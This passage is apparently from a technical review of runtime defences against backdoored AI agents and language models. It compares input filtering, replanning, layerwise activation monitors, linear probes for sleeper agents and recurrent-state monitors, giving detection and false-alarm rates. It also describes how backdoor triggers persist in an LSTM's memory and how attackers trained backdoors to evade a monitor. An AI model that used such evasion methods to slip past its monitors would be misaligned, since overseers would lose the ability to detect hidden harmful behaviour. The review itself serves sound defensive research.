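|---|---|---|
| None | 57.57% | 4.74% |
| Predictor trained on observations only | 86.59% | 15.01% |
| Predictor trained on observations and actions | 101.7% | 95.49% |

The figure above 100% probably reflects chance variation. The results are good, but they come from one simulated robot. The paper gives no false-alarm rate and tests no trigger that lasts longer than two steps. If a sticker stayed in view for 20 steps, the predictor would have to base each prediction on the one before, and its errors would accumulate.

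The method would be harder to apply to an agent that observes only part of its surroundings. When the grid-world agent moves up, three new squares come into view, and any of them may contain a hole. This can't be predicted, so the threshold would have to allow for unexpected observations. A trigger made of ordinary squares could then be mistaken for one of these.

For image inputs, *Recover Triggered States* suggests comparing the action the agent would take on the predicted observation with the action it would take on the actual one. This comparison could miss a trigger that the agent stores and only acts on later.

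An input defence prevents the backdoor from activating if it removes the trigger at the step when it arrives, because the LSTM then has nothing to store. If the defence misses that step, filtering later observations doesn't help, because they are normal and the trigger is already stored in the LSTM's cell state c and hidden state h.

A defence can also stop one kind of trigger but fail against another. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them, in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. They trained the model to ignore the main image and describe whatever small picture appeared in its top left corner. The attacker can choose the false description after training by inserting a suitable picture, or a faint noise pattern with features similar to that picture's. Shrinking or flipping every image cut the success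 rate of an older attack from 99.8% to 0%, but the new attack still succeeded about 99% of the time with an inserted picture and about 86% of the time with noise.

### Correcting behaviour

The defence in *Plan2Cleanse* needs no access to the agent's weights or internal values, but it does need a simulator. It works in two stages. Before deployment, a search program tries out sequences of an opponent's actions and looks for those that make the agent do badly. It scores each sequence by the agent's rewards with the sign reversed:

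Q = Σ γᵗ⁻¹(−rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later rewards less weight. The search found a trigger in 99.7% of attempts on backdoored humanoid agents and 94.6% of attempts on backdoored four-legged agents. It found none in clean agents.

During use, a program compares the opponent's actions with the triggers from the search. If one matches, the program simulates 500 futures, each four steps long, starting from variations on the agent's own action. It then takes the action with the highest total reward. This requires 2,000 simulated steps per decision. A simpler task, controlling a mobile phone network, required 50 steps and took about 26 milliseconds.

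With the trigger present, replanning raised the humanoid agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won only 47.0% of the time under the same conditions, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. The four-legged agent won 31.3% of its games with replanning and 40.3% after *PolicyCleanse* retraining.

A false alarm does less harm with replanning than with a reset, because the agent keeps its memory and the planner can still choose the action the agent would have taken. In the Atari games, the program never replanned on clean inputs.

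*Plan2Cleanse* is weak against a persistent backdoor because it stops replanning when the opponent's actions no longer match a known trigger. It treats the agent as memoryless, but an LSTM would still hold the trigger in its state when it regained control. Replanning at every step would take a lot of computation and might not help. The grid-world agent receives no reward until the run ends, so a four-step plan scores the same whether the agent is heading left or right, unless a hole or a corner is within reach.

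A defence that looks for unfamiliar behaviour without planning anything needs less computation. *TMT* (2026) tested this on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of the attacks used a box in the robot's view to redirect it to a goal chosen by the attacker. A detector of unfamiliar robot positions caught 85.8% of the triggered runs when its clean examples covered every task, with false alarms in 3.4% of clean runs. On new tasks, it caught 0.57% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 37.43% of clean runs.

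The redirected robot moved normally towards the wrong goal, much as the grid-world agent avoided holes on its way to the wrong corner. A behaviour monitor can in principle act long after the trigger has gone, because the wrong behaviour continues. But if the agent is competent, the monitor may detect little until the agent is close to the attacker's goal.

### Following activity from layer to layer

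Monitors of internal activity in networks without a recurrent state usually follow how a single input changes as it passes through the layers. A recurrent monitor follows how the same units change from one input to the next. If h with the subscript ℓ is the activity in layer ℓ, and cₜ is the cell state at step t, the two kinds of change are

across layers, for one input: hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, with l standing for ℓ

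across time, for the same units: cₜ − cₜ₋₁

A monitor that works across layers checks each input separately. If a robot's policy has no memory and the trigger has left the camera's view, the next input produces normal activity, so the monitor has nothing to detect. Transformer language models are a partial exception because the earlier text remains part of the input. A trigger word from the start of a conversation can still affect the layers many sentences later, until the software drops that text from the input.

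Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor of this kind for transformers. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt but does not yet write anything.
2. At the last token of the prompt, the monitor subtracts each layer's activity from the next layer's.
3. It scores how far each of these differences lies from its average over clean prompts, measured in standard deviations.
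4. It combines the scores from all the layers into one Mahalanobis distance.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software returns a standard safe reply instead of the model's answer.

The third step divides by the standard deviation, so a small shift counts heavily if it affects a value that hardly varies in clean prompts. The user needs 200 clean prompts and access to the model's internal values, but no examples of the trigger. The clean prompts must resemble those in actual use. General instructions did not work as a reference for emails or questions about code.

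Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four language models, each with 14 different planted backdoors:

| Model | Triggered prompts that got past the monitor | Same, leaving out one faulty model | False positives per clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The two faulty models sometimes produced the backdoor's output in response to clean prompts. Clean and triggered prompts therefore produced similar internal states, and the monitor missed about 77% of the triggered ones. Min and colleagues exclude these models from their main averages because the method assumes that the backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs, but a user could not be sure that it does. The grid-world backdoor would also break this assumption, because it sometimes switched on by itself.

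The false-positive rates are high. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% and attribute the excess to the small number of clean prompts. At 12.5% per prompt, a conversation with 20 independent prompts would have a 93% chance of at least one unnecessary refusal.

They also trained backdoors to evade the monitor, by adding the monitor's score on triggered prompts to the training loss. A mild penalty had no effect. With the strongest penalty, 4.0%, 16.5% and 76.5% of triggered prompts evaded the monitor for three different triggers. A monitor that watched only one layer missed between 35.0% and 98.5%. The results suggest that combining many measurements makes a monitor harder to evade, but that a determined attacker may still succeed. An attacker could train an LSTM in the same way.

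The detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* measures only the angle between the activity in successive layers. For each input it calculates

cos(h₀, h₁), cos(h₁, h₂), …, cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ)

where the last layer is l. A program called an isolation forest then learns from clean inputs which sequences are normal. It divides the data at random again and again, and treats an input as anomalous if it takes few divisions to separate from the rest. On the model Qwen3-VL, the detector caught all 500 triggered inputs, with 2.6% false positives. Its 92.4% detection rate, with 9.93% false positives, was for an older model, BLIP.

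The attack suited such a detector because it caused an abrupt change of angle. The attacker had added code to the model that shifted the activity in one layer whenever a certain token appeared. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could instead spread the shift over several layers.

The researchers then looked for the part of each input that had caused the alarm. For Qwen3-VL, they identified the trigger in 99.8% of cases, and removing it cleared the alarm in 98.2%. For BLIP, the figures were 94.0% and 87.8%. Replaying a recurrent agent's recent inputs with one changed at a time relies on the same idea, so these results are mildly encouraging for that check. But a recurrent agent's trigger may lie hundreds of inputs back, whereas in these tests it was always in the current one. The researchers also warn that an alarm does not prove that the model contains a backdoor.

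*TMT*'s own detector for robots has two parts, and it raises an alarm if either part does. The first checks whether the input tokens, the pieces into which the model divides its images and instruction, have a normal structure. The second predicts how the activity should change between two particular layers and measures the error. The first part also uses the average input from the previous decision, so *TMT* does not work purely across layers, but its memory covers only that one decision.

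The researchers fitted the detector to clean runs of three tasks and tested it on others:

| Attack | Effect | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

In a test with a real robot arm, the detector flagged every triggered run and raised no false alarms in 60 clean runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

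The results on new tasks depend on having already caught the attack on a familiar one. *TMT* chooses which pair of layers to monitor only after the first part of the detector has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task and a further check has confirmed it. A user who had never caught the attack would not know which layers to monitor. This matters a great deal for DropVLA, where the part of the detector that checks the input tokens detected only 15.2% of triggered runs on new tasks by itself.

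These methods do not transfer easily to the LSTM in the grid world. It had only two recurrent layers, and they differed in size (64 and 32 units), so a program could not subtract one layer's activity from the other's. The methods would be more useful in an agent that processes camera images through many layers before passing the result to an LSTM. A monitor on the image layers might detect the trigger before the LSTM stores it.

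### Detectors that learn what misbehaviour looks like

A user who has examples of an attack can train a detector to recognise it directly. Hidden State Forensics does this for language models, but according to Min and colleagues it needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, with a separate set for each type of threat. They found that LLMScan, another detector of this type, was better than their own monitor at recognising prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. However, LLMScan ran the model 65 to 113 times for each prompt.

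The need for examples is a serious drawback when the user does not know the trigger. Lin and colleagues, who included Hidden State Forensics in their tests, built a backdoor that lets the attacker create new triggers after training. This makes the problem worse, because examples of earlier triggers may not resemble later ones.

A linear probe is a simpler detector that multiplies each value in a layer's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Sleeper agents are language models that researchers at Anthropic trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a statement that the year is 2024, and then to act harmfully, such as by inserting security flaws into code.

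The researchers built their probes without triggered examples, by comparing the model's activity when it answered yes and when it answered no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This method requires much less information than Hidden State Forensics. The probes predicted, with an AUC above 99%, when the model was about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that the training might have made the signal unusually easy to find. The probes might work less well on a model whose harmful behaviour arose in another way.

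A similar method could work for a recurrent network only if the user knew what to contrast. An agent in a grid cannot answer a question about danger, but the user could train a probe to read its destination from c, much as Bush and colleagues did with the planned routes of their Sokoban agent. The probe would raise an alarm if the destination was not the one the user intended. It would not depend on the state being unusual, so a U-turn would not necessarily set it off. However, training it would require examples of the agent heading for different destinations, and the destination is the same in every clean run in the grid world.

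More recently, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored language models and checked whether the backdoor had changed the direction in the models' activity that corresponds to refusing a request. In most of the six models they compared, the direction was almost as strong as in a clean model, and they judged the difference unusable for detection. They examined the models offline, not during triggered runs, so a runtime probe might still work.

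Hughes and colleagues also argue that a defender cannot find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants to achieve. Language models contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish after reading "Respond Spanish:". A detector that looks for any such switch will therefore raise many false alarms. The same problem arises when a recurrent agent stores a legitimate instruction or remembers a detour. Min and colleagues show that a monitor can catch many backdoors without information about the attacker's aim, but its false-positive rates suggest that the objection is partly right.

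### Which defences complement a state monitor

A defence is most useful alongside a state monitor if it acts at a different time or misses different attacks. Input defences, for example, act before the network stores anything. If one of them stopped 80% of triggers and the state monitor caught 70% of the rest, only 6% would escape both. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, but a trigger that resembles normal observations might evade the input defence and also produce a state that resembles a normal memory. Using both defences would also produce more false alarms than using either alone.

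*Recover Triggered States* could also help after an alarm, when the user has to work out which past input caused the shift. The predictor could list the recent observations that differed most from its predictions and supply a replacement for each. The monitor could then reset the LSTM and replay the corrected sequence, which would restore most of the agent's legitimate memory. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

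The search stage of *Plan2Cleanse* could help the user tune a state monitor, which is difficult without triggered runs. If the search finds action sequences that activate the backdoor, the user can record c and h during those runs and use them to choose the monitor's settings. The resulting detection rate would still be only an estimate, because the attacker's own trigger may shift the state differently. Once the user has found a backdoor, it may be better not to deploy the network at all.

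Replanning could also serve as the fallback after an alarm, if the simulator is accurate and rewards come often enough to guide a short plan. *Plan2Cleanse* uses the suspect network to complete its simulated futures, but a fallback planner should do this only after resetting the network's state.

A monitor that works across layers adds less to a state monitor if the two read the same network, because an unfamiliar but harmless input can disturb both the layers and the recurrent state. Combining them is still worthwhile if the trigger is brief, since the cross-layer monitor can respond when the trigger arrives while the state monitor checks for a lasting effect. SpectralGuard and CLASP address a different threat, text that damages a Mamba model's memory.

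### The defences side by side

The published rates do not show which defence is best, because the tasks, attacks and units of counting differ. Even the same detector can perform very differently against different attacks. *TMT* also tested TrustVLA, another detector for robots. Against the BadVLA attack, TrustVLA caught 100% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 0.57% of clean runs. Against GoBA, with the same type of robot policy and the same set of tasks, it caught 18% and raised false alarms in 50.86%.

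The choice of clean examples can matter just as much. An adapted version of *DUP*, the detector that measures distances from the average clean input, caught 4.86% of GoBA runs on new tasks and raised no false alarms. With clean examples from every task, it caught 99.2% but raised false alarms in 62.8% of clean runs. A fair comparison would have to run every defence on the same backdoored recurrent agent, with the same clean runs and the same limit on false alarms per run.

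| Defence | What it needs | Can it act after the trigger has gone? | Response | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace projection | Clean observations | No | Alters every observation | Does not raise alarms |
| *Recover Triggered States* | Clean runs and predictable surroundings | No | Substitutes a predicted observation | No rate given |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | A simulator with rewards | Only while actions match a known trigger | Plans a new action | No triggers found in clean agents |
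| Layerwise fingerprints from Min and colleagues | 200 clean prompts and internal values | Only if the trigger is still in the text | Gives a safe standard reply | 12.5% to 15.7% per prompt |
| Layer-angle detector for vision-language models | Clean inputs and internal values | Only if the trigger is still in the input | Alerts a person | 2.6% and 9.93% per input |
| *TMT* | Clean runs, internal values and one earlier detection | Hardly, as it looks back only one decision | Raises an alarm | 0% to 8.57% per run |
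| Linear probe for sleeper agents | Contrasting answers and internal values | Only if the trigger still affects the model's activity | Raises an alarm | Depends on the threshold |
| Recurrent state monitor | Clean runs, c and h | Yes, while the state remains abnormal | Reports or resets | Not yet measured |
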